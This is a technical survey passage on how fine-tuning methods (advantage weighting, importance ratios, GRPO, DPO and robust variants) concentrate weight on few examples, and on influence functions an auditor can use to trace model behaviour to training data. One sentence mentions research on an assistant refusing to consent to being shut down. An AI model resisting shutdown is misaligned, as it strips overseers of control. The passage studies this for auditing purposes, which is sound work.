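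Best-of-n selection wastes data. If the developer had many responses to each prompt, weighting each response by its percentile rank raised to the power n − 1 would produce the same target distribution as best-of-n. For n = 4, the effective sample size (ESS) would be 44% of the responses instead of 25%.

### Versions for language models

Methods that apply these ideas to language models limit the weights in different ways. A-LoL, introduced in *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023), discards every response with a negative advantage and weights the rest by the advantage itself instead of its exponential. It also multiplies each weight by the response's importance ratio, clipped to stay near 1. A small network provides the baseline for the advantage by predicting, from the prompt, the reward the starting model would get.

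A-LoL weights examples in proportion to their advantages, so it has no temperature to set, and rescaling the rewards leaves the ESS unchanged. If the advantages were normally distributed around zero, the ESS would be 32% of the original dataset, ignoring the importance ratios. However, Baheti and colleagues also draw examples in proportion to their advantages, which makes the combined weight the advantage squared and would lower the ESS to 17%. On a standard test of helpful and harmless conversation with a 7-billion-parameter model, A-LoL reached an average reward similar to DPO's and varied less between runs. Human judges rated its responses the most helpful and safe of the methods compared.

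Advantage-induced policy alignment, another method from 2023, also avoids exponential weights. It uses a squared-error loss to bring log π_θ(y | x) close to the starting model's log-probability plus A/β. At the start of training, the gradient on a response is proportional to A/β, so tripling the advantage triples the gradient. Negative advantages reverse the gradient's direction, so the ESS formula does not apply directly.

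He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, keep the exponential and use two KL penalties. One, with strength α, ties the model to a fixed reference model, and the other, with strength β, ties it to the model that wrote the latest responses. The same derivation as before gives the weight

(π_ref(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(α/(α+β)) · exp(A/(α+β))

The sum α + β now acts as the temperature. The first factor reduces the weight of responses that are much more probable under the latest model than under the reference model. In most experiments, the researchers sampled four responses to each prompt, subtracted the average score from each score, and rescaled the resulting advantages to a standard deviation of 1. They set α + β to 0.05 and capped the product of the two factors at 20.

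These settings match the last row of the table on capping. Ignoring the first factor, any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above average gets the maximum weight, so the method is close to fine-tuning on the better half of the responses. The first factor changes this threshold only slightly. With α at a tenth of the total, a response that is 10 nats more probable than under the reference model needs an advantage of 0.20 instead of 0.15 to get the maximum weight.

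He et al. tried totals of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, and only 0.1 gave clearly worse results. If the advantages were roughly normal, the effective sample size (ESS) would have been between 44% and 49% of the responses at every setting, which may explain why the temperature made so little difference. The ESS does not explain why 0.1 did worse. Raising or lowering the cap from 20 reduced performance.

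He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on scores from a larger model and asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the trained model's responses with the reference model's. They also fine-tuned the model on the best of four responses.

| Task | Direct Advantage Regression | Best of four | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 98.3% | 98.1% | 78.5% |
| Helpfulness | 92.7% | 88.3% | 89.8% |
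| Harmlessness | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.6% |

Best-of-four has win rates close to the weighted method's on two of the three tasks, although its summaries were much longer, averaging 409 characters against 250. Most of the benefit on those tasks could therefore come from selecting good responses, regardless of their exact weights.

The researchers also tried sampling just one response per prompt, which leaves no others to supply a baseline for that prompt. Results on the helpfulness task remained close to the best. This seems at odds with Peng and colleagues' experiments, where the baseline was important. The cap may explain the difference, because it prevents high-scoring prompts from getting nearly all the weight.

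Du and colleagues keep Z(x), which serves a similar purpose to a baseline for each prompt, and use no cap or separate baseline. They estimate Z(x) from groups of eight training examples. For each prompt, they score all eight responses in the group, seven of which answer other prompts. They then multiply each exp(r/β) by the starting model's probability of that response given the prompt, and average the results.

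Taken literally, this estimate usually makes the weight independent of the reward. A response to some other prompt is extremely improbable given this one, so the prompt's own response usually supplies almost the entire average. Dividing by that average cancels exp(r/β) and leaves a weight of about 8/π_old(y | x). Training worked, so the software presumably rescales the probabilities. An auditor would need the logged weights to know how concentrated they were, especially since the paper gives no value for β.

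In Du and colleagues' tests, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model with the weighted method gave an average reward of 62.1, compared with 59.5 for DPO. When both methods started from a model that had already been through SFT, the averages were 68.3 and 68.0. The reward model that set the weights also scored the answers, which may favour the weighted method. GPT-4 judged the weighted method's answers better in most comparisons, though not for every model.

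### A guaranteed minimum

A developer can guarantee a minimum ESS by limiting the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. *AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that learn to handle objects from demonstrations. In each batch of 256 examples, it rescales the advantages to run from 0 to 1, then sets each weight to exp(kÃ), where Ã is the rescaled advantage and k is 3. (The paper calls this multiplier β, but it works as the inverse of a temperature.) Every weight then lies between 1 and R = e³, or about 20.

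They prove that

ESS ≥ 4nR / (1 + R)²

As any one weight increases from 1 to R, the ESS rises, falls, or rises and then falls, so it is lowest when every weight is either 1 or R. In the worst case, a fraction 1/(1 + R) of the examples, about 12 of the 256, have weight R. Those 12 hold about half the total weight, and the ESS is 46.3. The ESS can't fall below this however badly the advantages are estimated, and no single example can hold more than about 7% of a batch's weight.

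Ordinary batches should have an ESS well above the minimum. The highest and lowest of 256 normally distributed advantages are about 5.7 standard deviations (σ) apart, so k = 3 corresponds to a temperature of roughly 1.9σ and an ESS of about 190. One extreme score widens the range, which squeezes the other examples' rescaled advantages together and makes their weights more even.

Tang and colleagues varied k on four simulated tasks for a robotic hand, with and without the rescaling. The success rates below are approximate. The minimum ESS applies only to the rescaled advantages.

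| k | Minimum ESS out of 256 | Success with rescaled advantages | Success with raw advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 59.5% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 46 | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 5 | 7 | 60.5% | 45% |
| 10 | no useful minimum | 58.5% | 37% |

With rescaling, performance stayed within about three points even when the guarantee no longer held. For normally distributed advantages, k = 10 would correspond to an ESS of around a dozen, so concentrating the weight on few examples apparently did little harm on these tasks.

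Tang and colleagues attribute the poor results with raw advantages to too much weight falling on too few examples. This may be right, but the scale of the rewards makes it doubtful. A robot earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so accurate advantages would probably span less than 1, which would make the raw weights more even than the rescaled ones. Training with equal weights gave 55.9%, well above any result with raw advantages. Either the estimated advantages were much too large or something else went wrong, and logging the ESS in those runs would help show which.

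A separate set of runs on the same tasks compared ways of using the advantages. The full method succeeded 62.2% of the time. Keeping only the top half of the demonstrations and weighting them equally gave 60.2%, about two thirds of the full method's improvement over weighting all demonstrations equally. Shuffling the advantages among the demonstrations kept the weights as concentrated as before but assigned them arbitrarily, and success dropped to 55.3%.

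## Weights that nobody chose: importance ratios, group scores and preference losses

Developers set the temperature for exponential advantage weights, and an auditor can look it up. Several common training methods have no such setting but can weight examples just as unequally. Their weights depend on probabilities, scores and margins that change at every step, so an auditor needs a log from the run to know what the weights were.

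### Where importance ratios come from

In reinforcement learning, generating the responses often takes over 80% of the computing time (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When to Stop Reusing*). Developers therefore let one copy of the model generate responses while another trains, or they train several times on the same responses. Either way, the current model π differs from the older model μ that generated the responses. The two also differ because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, even from identical parameters (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*).

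Importance sampling corrects for these differences. The average of a quantity f, here the advantage times the gradient, over the responses that π would write equals a weighted average over those that μ did write:

Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · f(y)

The weight π(y)/μ(y) is the importance ratio. Because a model writes one token at a time, it is a product of T token ratios for a response of T tokens:

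π(y | x)/μ(y | x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / μ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

If each token of a 500-token response is 1% more probable under π than under μ, the ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If each token is 1% less probable, the ratio is about 1/152. The weights of two responses can therefore differ by a factor of about 22,000 even though π and μ differ by only 1% on each token.

The ratios average 1 over μ's responses, so at most one response in 145 can have a ratio of 145 or more. Many batches will contain no such response, and an occasional batch will contain one that outweighs all the others combined. In a batch of 16 where one response has a ratio of 145 and the others have a ratio of 1, that response holds 91% of the weight and the effective sample size (ESS) is 1.2. A response's ratio is large when training has recently made it more probable, regardless of whether the response is good.

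### What happens when the ESS collapses

Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from MATH, with a reward for matching the correct final answer. Each batch had 32 prompts with 16 responses each, written by a copy of the model up to ten updates old. The team weighted each whole response by its importance ratio and capped the weights at 8. They logged the effective sample size (ESS) of the uncapped ratios as a share of the batch, the KL divergence between the model that wrote the responses and the model being trained, and accuracy on 500 held-out problems. The ESS share declined and then collapsed, the KL divergence spiked, and both the reward and the held-out accuracy fell sharply. The same pattern appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy dropped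 almost to zero within about 50 steps.

Their remedy has two parts. The first scales the learning rate η to the ESS:

η_used = η · √(ESS share of this batch / ESS share with fresh data)

The square root comes from a rule of thumb for Adam-type optimisers that a batch k times larger can support a learning rate √k times higher. A batch whose ESS share is a quarter of normal therefore gets half the usual learning rate. The denominator was 1 for MATH but 0.55 for a tool-use task with responses of up to 12,288 tokens. Over responses that long, differences between the two pieces of software can apparently reduce the ESS by nearly half, even without any delay.

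A smaller step does not change the shares within a batch, so a dominant response still decides the direction of the update. The second part of the remedy deals with this by choosing the baseline b to minimise the variance:

b = Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖² Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖²

Here wᵢ is the ratio, Rᵢ the reward and ‖gᵢ‖ the size of the gradient. Suppose one response has a ratio of 8 and a reward of 1, fifteen others have a ratio of 1 and a reward of 0, and all the gradients are the same size. If the baseline is the average reward, the first response's gradient is multiplied by 7.5, which is 120 times the size of any other response's multiplier. The formula gives a baseline of 0.81, which reduces the first response's multiplier to 1.5, less than twice the size of any other. The ESS of the ratios is the same with either baseline, so an auditor should also log this multiplier, which is the ratio times the advantage.

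With both parts in place, delayed data gave about the same accuracy as fresh data in less time.

| Task | Delay in updates | Accuracy, fresh data | Accuracy, delayed data | GPU-hours, fresh | GPU-hours, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| Competition problems with tool use | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

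The tool-use run was 2.5 times faster, partly because it needed 220 steps instead of 300. Training also stayed stable with data up to 128 updates old.

These results do not prove that a low ESS causes the collapse. The ESS and the KL divergence are calculated from the same two sets of probabilities, so one may just react sooner than the other. The remedy provides better evidence, since each part of it helped on its own. But a fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable at similar ESS levels, although the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. So a low ESS seems dangerous mainly when combined with large steps.

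In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown using only responses from the untrained model. Weighting by importance ratios kept the model close to one trained on fresh data until step 11, when the effective sample size (ESS) fell below half. A normal approximation had predicted that this would happen at step 14, but the actual ratios had a heavier tail than it assumed. Switching to responses from the current model whenever the ESS dropped below half prevented later collapses.

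Equal weights would have been worse. When Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, training on fresh responses raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%. With old responses, accuracy ended at 20.9% with importance ratios and 0.2% without them. The ratios concentrate the weight, but they also correct a real mismatch, so removing them to raise the ESS may do more damage than the concentration did.

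### Capping, discarding and shrinking the ratios

Developers limit extreme ratios in several ways, and each biases the update. The table shows some of these methods applied to the batch of 16 with one ratio of 145.

| Rule | Largest weight | Its share | ESS | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 145 | 91% | 1.2 | None on average, but very noisy |
| Cap at 8 | 8 | 35% | 6.7 | Counts responses the current model favours too little |
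| Discard above 8 | 1 | 7% | 15 | Leaves those responses out |
| Raise ratios to the power 0.38 | 6.6 | 30% | 8 | Aims at a blend of the old and current models |
| Take the 500th root | 1.01 | 6% | 16 | Aims almost entirely at the old model |

The last rule, length normalisation, replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. Its ESS is nearly perfect because it removes almost all of the correction.

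Huang and colleagues tried capping and discarding importance ratios, using whole-response, token and length-normalised versions with thresholds of 2 and 8. Capping whole-response ratios at 8 delayed collapse the longest, but no rule reliably prevented it. Discarding whole responses sometimes removed nearly all of them, leaving almost nothing to learn from.

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* applies the power rule to each prompt with the largest exponent between 0 and 1 that keeps the effective sample size (ESS) above a chosen share. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way on responses 32 updates old averaged 44.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for the best alternative, which discards tokens with extreme ratios. That alternative failed in Huang and colleagues' tests, where it sometimes discarded nearly every token. The results may differ because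 Huang and colleagues' system mixed responses of different ages. The paper on the power rule does not establish how large the bias is in small groups of responses.

Many programs avoid the product and weight each token by its own ratio. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that this only approximates the correct gradient, because a token's weight ignores how much the probability of the text before it has changed. If the old model opened a response with an apology that the current model would almost never write, the apology gets a tiny weight, but the tokens after it still count at about full weight.

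Token ratios can also become extreme one at a time. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, its ratio is 100. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method that compares several responses to the same prompt, limits such ratios by maximising, for each token, the smaller of

ratio · A  and  clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) · A

where A is the response's advantage, clip() moves the ratio to the nearest value between 0.8 and 1.2, and those limits are typical settings. With A = 1 and a ratio of 100, the smaller value is 1.2. It doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the token has no gradient. With A = −1, the smaller value is −100, so the token pushes the model with 100 times the ordinary weight. Miao and colleagues describe this gap in the protection. It means that the heaviest weights fall on rare tokens in bad responses that have recently become more probable. If the score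 is a judgment about values, what the model learns to avoid could depend on a handful of such tokens.

Miao and colleagues trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters several times on each batch. The models learned faster at first, and then their performance fell sharply. As it fell, the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, changed abruptly, while the other layers stayed steady. Stopping reuse when that layer's gradient surged let the models learn from up to 2.93 times fewer responses with no loss in final performance. Logging that gradient takes little compute, and an auditor could use surges in it to find batches worth inspecting.

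### Group scores

GRPO can concentrate weight even when every ratio is 1. For each prompt it samples G responses, subtracts their average score and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure, and n of the G responses succeed. The average is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n/G · (1 − n/G)). Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *sGPO*, work out the advantage of each success:

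(1 − n/G) / √(n/G · (1 − n/G)) = √((G − n)/n)

A single success therefore gets √(G − 1), the largest advantage possible. By the same steps, each failure gets −√(n/(G − n)). Using the size of each advantage as its weight, the ESS is 4n(G − n)/G. For G = 16:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.75 |
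| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 16 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 3.75 |

When a prompt has 16 sampled responses, a lone success has 15 times the weight of each failure and half of the prompt's total weight. The same is true of a lone failure among successes. If a model handles a dangerous request well fifteen times and badly once, the bad response has as much weight as the fifteen good ones combined, which is probably what the developer wants.

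Dividing by the standard deviation also shifts weight between prompts. The absolute advantages for a prompt with one success add up to 48% of the total for an evenly split prompt, compared with 23% without the division.

Prompts on which all the responses succeed or all fail contribute nothing. If a model already behaves as desired every time on 9,000 of 10,000 prompts, the update comes entirely from the other 1,000. Sudalairaj and colleagues use this to save computing time. They sample eight responses to each prompt before training, drop the prompts that the model nearly always solves and most of those it never solves, and set G for the rest to about one over the success rate, so that each group should contain about one success. With a success rate of one in eight and G = 8, about 39% of groups have exactly one success, and that response gets an advantage of 2.65. On mathematics problems,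 a 7-billion-parameter model reached similar accuracy with 2.5 times less computation.

A lone success may be a scoring error. Suppose a judge model wrongly passes 1% of bad responses, and the model being trained never answers a certain prompt well. With 16 responses, there is a 14% chance that exactly one passes by mistake. That response then gets the maximum advantage of 3.87, whereas the same mistake would get about 1 on a prompt where half the responses pass. Continuous scores can cause a related problem. If a reward model gives 16 equally good responses scores that differ by a few thousandths, dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to the usual size, and the model trains on noise.

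### From mathematics to values

Nearly all the evidence on ratios and group scores comes from mathematics, arithmetic puzzles, tool use and other tasks whose answers a program can check. None of these experiments measured whether the model's stances or refusals changed.

The same arithmetic applies to value-related data, since it depends only on probabilities, lengths and scores, but its effects may differ. Refusals are often short, and a 1% shift per token over 50 tokens gives a ratio of only 1.6, so extreme whole-response ratios are more likely in long answers, such as detailed advice. A short refusal can still have an extreme ratio if the probability of its opening words changes suddenly. If the probability of opening with "I can't" rises from 1% to 50%, those words alone multiply the ratio by 50.

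The warning signs seen in mathematics may not carry over to values. In mathematics, a few dominant responses eventually ruin accuracy, so the developer notices. A dominant response about immigration or medical advice might shift the model's stance without lowering any score the developer tracks. The stability results are therefore weak evidence that values don't change. To test this directly, a developer could ask the model the same value questions throughout training and compare runs that differ only in how they limit the ratios.

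### How DPO weights preference pairs

DPO doesn't use importance ratios or group scores, but its loss contains a weight of its own. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the margin is

m = β · [log π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

where π_ref is the frozen starting model. The loss is −log σ(m). The derivative of log σ(m) is σ(−m), so the chain rule gives the gradient

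−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

The term in brackets is the direction that separates the two responses, and σ(−m) is the pair's weight. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, the weight falls to 0.02 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 4, and rises to 0.98 for one that it ranks wrongly by the same margin. No weight can exceed 1, so a single pair cannot dominate a large batch the way a response with a ratio of 145 can, though a group of pairs that the model keeps ranking wrongly still can.

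Mislabelled pairs are such a group. Suppose 10,000 pairs all teach the same preference, but 10% of them have their labels reversed and the model cannot distinguish them. The correct pairs raise the margin m until the reversed pairs cancel their effect, at m = log 9, or about 2.2. Each correct pair then has a weight of 0.1 and each reversed pair a weight of 0.9. The reversed pairs are a tenth of the data but have half the total weight, as they would at any error rate, and the ESS is 3,600. If the model can memorise individual pairs, the reversed ones eventually lose weight too, but only after the model has learned them. Real preference datasets, including OLMo 2's, contain mislabelled pairs.

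A pair with a high weight is not necessarily an error. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, note that a pair with a low margin may be a mistake or a hard example worth learning. The difference matters for values because, when a developer uses DPO to change a model's stance, the model ranks the correct pairs wrongly, so those pairs need their high weight.

### What robust losses do

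Two well-known variants of DPO adjust for an error rate ε that the developer supplies. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. Its gradient has the weight σ(−m) − ε. Robust DPO (rDPO) corrects the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on clean labels. Its weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). One variant subtracts a constant and the other adds one, which has opposite effects on the reversed pairs. At the balance point in the example above:

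| Loss | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a reversed pair | Share of weight on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.225 | 1.025 | 34% |

Under cDPO, the correct pairs stop raising the margin while the reversed pairs keep lowering it, so it falls back to about 1.5. The correct pairs keep enough influence under rDPO to outweigh the reversed ones.

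Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested cDPO and rDPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They reversed some of the labels at random in a set of 19,852 general-purpose preference pairs and gave both methods the true error rate. They then used a reward model to compare the resulting models with one trained by DPO on clean labels. A score of 50% means the two models are equally good.

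| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The first three rows fit the arithmetic. The last two methods don't need the true error rate and assess each pair by its margin. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, gives a pair full weight if the model roughly agrees with the label and less if the model clearly disagrees. *PLC-DPO* (2026) mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, according to how likely a reversal seems. It still requires prior probabilities, two temperatures and a maximum strength for the correction.

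These two methods mostly fail to identify the reversed labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the reversed pairs and 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its weight on reversed labels and spread it evenly, so it identified them no better than chance, yet it scored just as well. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed, so much of their advantage probably comes from a generally milder loss.

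Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, ran a test that bears more directly on values. They trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and had GPT-5.1 compare each method's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the same reversed labels. The table gives the share of 800 comparisons that each method won. Ties were common, so a figure below 50% can still mean more wins than losses.

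| Method | 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 18.6% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| rDPO | 44.5% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| Dr.DPO | 60.5% | 60.6% | 39.9% |
| Learned weights | 65.1% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

cDPO lost more comparisons than it won at every error rate, and the others won more than they lost. Dr.DPO guards against errors by giving less weight to pairs with a high loss. In the last row, a small network learns each pair's weight by checking whether the model ranks the two responses the same way after the prompt has gone through machine translation into Chinese and back. With 20% of the labels reversed, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.54 and reversed ones 0.39. At 40% the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so it could hardly tell them apart. On a summarisation task it did better, with 0.72 against 0.33 at the lower rate.

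### Error rates and honest disagreement

A developer who uses rDPO needs a roughly correct estimate of the label error rate. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 30%, the average push on the margin never falls below 0.5, its value at the start of training on clean labels. The model therefore keeps changing however well it already ranks the pairs. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no label errors, rDPO's relative error was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for plain DPO.

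One way to estimate the labeling error rate is to ask a second person to label a random sample. If both people err independently at rate ε, they disagree on a share 2ε(1 − ε) of the pairs, so 18% disagreement suggests an error rate of 10%. But on questions of value, two careful people can disagree without either making a mistake, and this estimate would count their disagreement as error.

Methods that avoid a global rate have a similar difficulty. Luo and colleagues prove that, even if the true margin d were known and a reversal were as likely as not, the best possible test for whether a single label was reversed would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). This error rate is 10% where nine people in ten prefer one response, but 40% where people split 60 to 40, which is barely better than a coin toss. Methods are therefore least able to distinguish an error from a minority opinion on contested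 topics.

Real errors may also follow a pattern, which random flips do not test. Cho and colleagues reversed labels so that shorter responses tended to win. Once 20% or more of the labels were reversed this way, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with Dr.DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than one trained with plain DPO. The model may have learned to prefer short responses, so that Dr.DPO treated correct pairs as errors and gave them less weight. Cho and colleagues' own method did better. It lowers the weight of pairs whose margins shrink most under a small change to the model's parameters. But in a run with 20% random flips, about 70% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had correct labels.

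All methods that weight a pair by the model's own margins favour the preferences the model has already learned. If most labellers share a bias, the model learns it, and the pairs that contradict it lose weight. A developer who wants to keep a minority view in the data should therefore check by topic which pairs a robust loss has down-weighted before trusting the result.

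## Estimating which examples changed the model

Equally weighted examples can differ in influence, so an auditor also has to estimate how much the model would change without each one. Influence functions make this estimate from a single trained model.

### From the question to the formula

Let f be a number that measures some behaviour, such as the log-probability that a model declines to say how many sleeping pills are dangerous. The auditor wants to know how f would differ if the training data left out example z. In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel studied the effect of a simpler change, a tiny shift in the weight of one example. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied the idea to neural networks in 2017, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled it to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

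Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss J, so that the gradient of J is zero. Now add ε times the loss on z. The minimum moves by a small amount Δ, and the total gradient must be zero at the new position. To a first approximation, this means

HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, and ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. Solving for Δ and multiplying by the gradient of f gives the change in behaviour:

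change in f ≈ −ε · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

If J is an average over n examples and training multiplies the loss on z by w, then deleting z corresponds to ε = −w/n, so

effect of deleting z ≈ (w/n) · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient of the behaviour, ∇f, shows which parameter changes would raise or lower f. The example's gradient, ∇ℓ(z), shows in which direction and how strongly z pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, determines how far the parameters move in response. If many examples already constrain a combination of parameters, the loss curves steeply and one more example changes that combination very little. The same push moves the parameters much further where the loss is nearly flat, so three examples about sleeping-pill doses can matter a great deal if nothing else in the data bears on the subject.

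The weight w multiplies the rest of the estimate. As with a single training step, a large w has no effect if the example's gradient is negligible or moves the parameters in a direction that leaves f unchanged. Some weights, such as σ(−m) in DPO, are already part of ∇ℓ(z), so multiplying by them again counts them twice.

### One heavy example among a hundred

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and the loss on an example with value x is ½(θ − x)². Ninety-nine examples have value 0 and weight 1, and one has value 1 and weight 20. Training sets θ to the weighted mean, which is 20/119, or 0.168. Without the heavy example, θ would be exactly 0, so that one example accounts for the entire difference, even though the effective sample size (ESS) is fairly large at 119²/499, or about 28.

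Let f be θ itself. The heavy example's gradient is 0.168 − 1 = −0.832, its w/n is 0.2, and the Hessian is 119/100, or 1.19. The formula predicts that deleting the example changes θ by 0.2 × (−0.832) / 1.19 = −0.140, while the exact change is −0.168.

| Deleted | First-order estimate | Exact change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| The heavy example | −0.140 | −0.168 |
| One of the other 99 | +0.0014 | +0.0014 |
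| All of the other 99 | +0.140 | +0.832 |

The first estimate is too small because the formula holds the Hessian fixed, although the heavy example supplies 20 of the 119 units of curvature. In this model, the estimate falls short by exactly the example's share of the total weight, here 17%. If an example had 90% of the weight, the formula would predict an effect of 0.09 when the true effect was 0.9. Influence functions can therefore be least accurate for the examples with the most weight.

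If the heavy example had a value of 0, the weights and the ESS would be the same as before, but deleting that example would change nothing.

### Scoring a real dataset

The first step is to express a value as a quantity with a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a specific answer, such as an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. They ran their calculations only on pretrained models, so their results help explain why the assistant could give such an answer, but not why fine-tuning led it to do so.

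Paulo and colleagues measured a tendency across the judge-scored answers to all 44 of their prompts. From each answer's score they subtracted the average for its prompt. The behaviour is then

f = Σ (sᵢ − s̄) · log π(yᵢ | x)

where sᵢ is the score of answer yᵢ and s̄ is the average. If two answers score 8 and 2, their gradients get weights of +3 and −3. Whatever the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels, and what remains is mostly the difference between good and bad advice.

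The second step is to compute a gradient for every training example. Each gradient has one number per trainable parameter, so many developers study models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to each layer and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Even with LoRA, each gradient in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 42 million numbers and took up 160 megabytes. The team compressed each one to 256 kilobytes with a random projection, which approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. This cut the storage for their 15,000 examples from 2.4 terabytes to under 4 gigabytes.

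The third step is to approximate the Hessian. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million parameters, so its part of the Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues use a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part from two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Here each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, and inverting the two separately gives the inverse of that layer's part. A final correction, which is missing from the otherwise identical K-FAC method, adjusts the curvature in each direction to match the gradients observed there. The software also adds a small constant, called damping, to the curvature so that nearly flat directions don't produce enormous scores.

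Finally, to rank the examples, the software multiplies ∇f by the inverse Hessian once, then takes the inner product of the result with each example's gradient. Computing those gradients for a fine-tuning set takes roughly as long as one pass of training. For a whole pretraining corpus, it would take as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of their corpus.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested models on invented facts and found that the evidence in a training document usually sits in a few tokens, so averaging scores over the whole document obscures it. Adding up only the highest token scores raised the share of relevant documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Averaging could well also obscure the relevant part of a safety example, such as a single sentence in a long answer that gives a helpline number.

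### Cheaper methods

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and compares ∇f directly with each example's gradient. TrackStar compresses the gradients with a random projection and applies a rough correction for curvature. MAGIC instead works backwards through every step of the training run. *dattri-LLM* (2026) compares several of these methods by how well their rankings match a leave-one-out measure of each example's effect. The times are for 64 measured behaviours on one GPU.

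| Method | Rank correlation, smallest model | Time | Rank correlation, Olmo 3 7B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83 | 1,265 s | ran out of memory | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 17 s | 0.40 | 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC with compression | 0.70 | 15 s | 0.30 | 126 s |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 34 s | 0.37 | 368 s |

On the larger model, TrackStar comes close to full EK-FAC in about a ninth of the time, though no method does well there. A correlation of 0.4 is enough to make a shortlist, but many individual examples are still badly misranked.

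The Hessian matters less in some settings than in others. When Paulo and colleagues ranked examples of bad advice, EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity. In the pretraining experiments in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of three methods.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test answers with a direction v in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at one layer. Researchers can find directions that track a trait such as "evil" or flattery. Concept Influence sets f to the strength of v and otherwise uses the full formula. Projection difference drops the Hessian and calculates

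v · [a(training response) − a(the model's own response)]

where a is the activation before fine-tuning. The vector filter, a simple activation probe, keeps only the first term. The last column below scales the measured times up to the 2,152,112 SFT examples in one of the Olmo 3 sets.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for the Olmo 3 set |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 s | 29 days |
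| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | 29 days |
| Projection difference | 142 s | 3.5 days |
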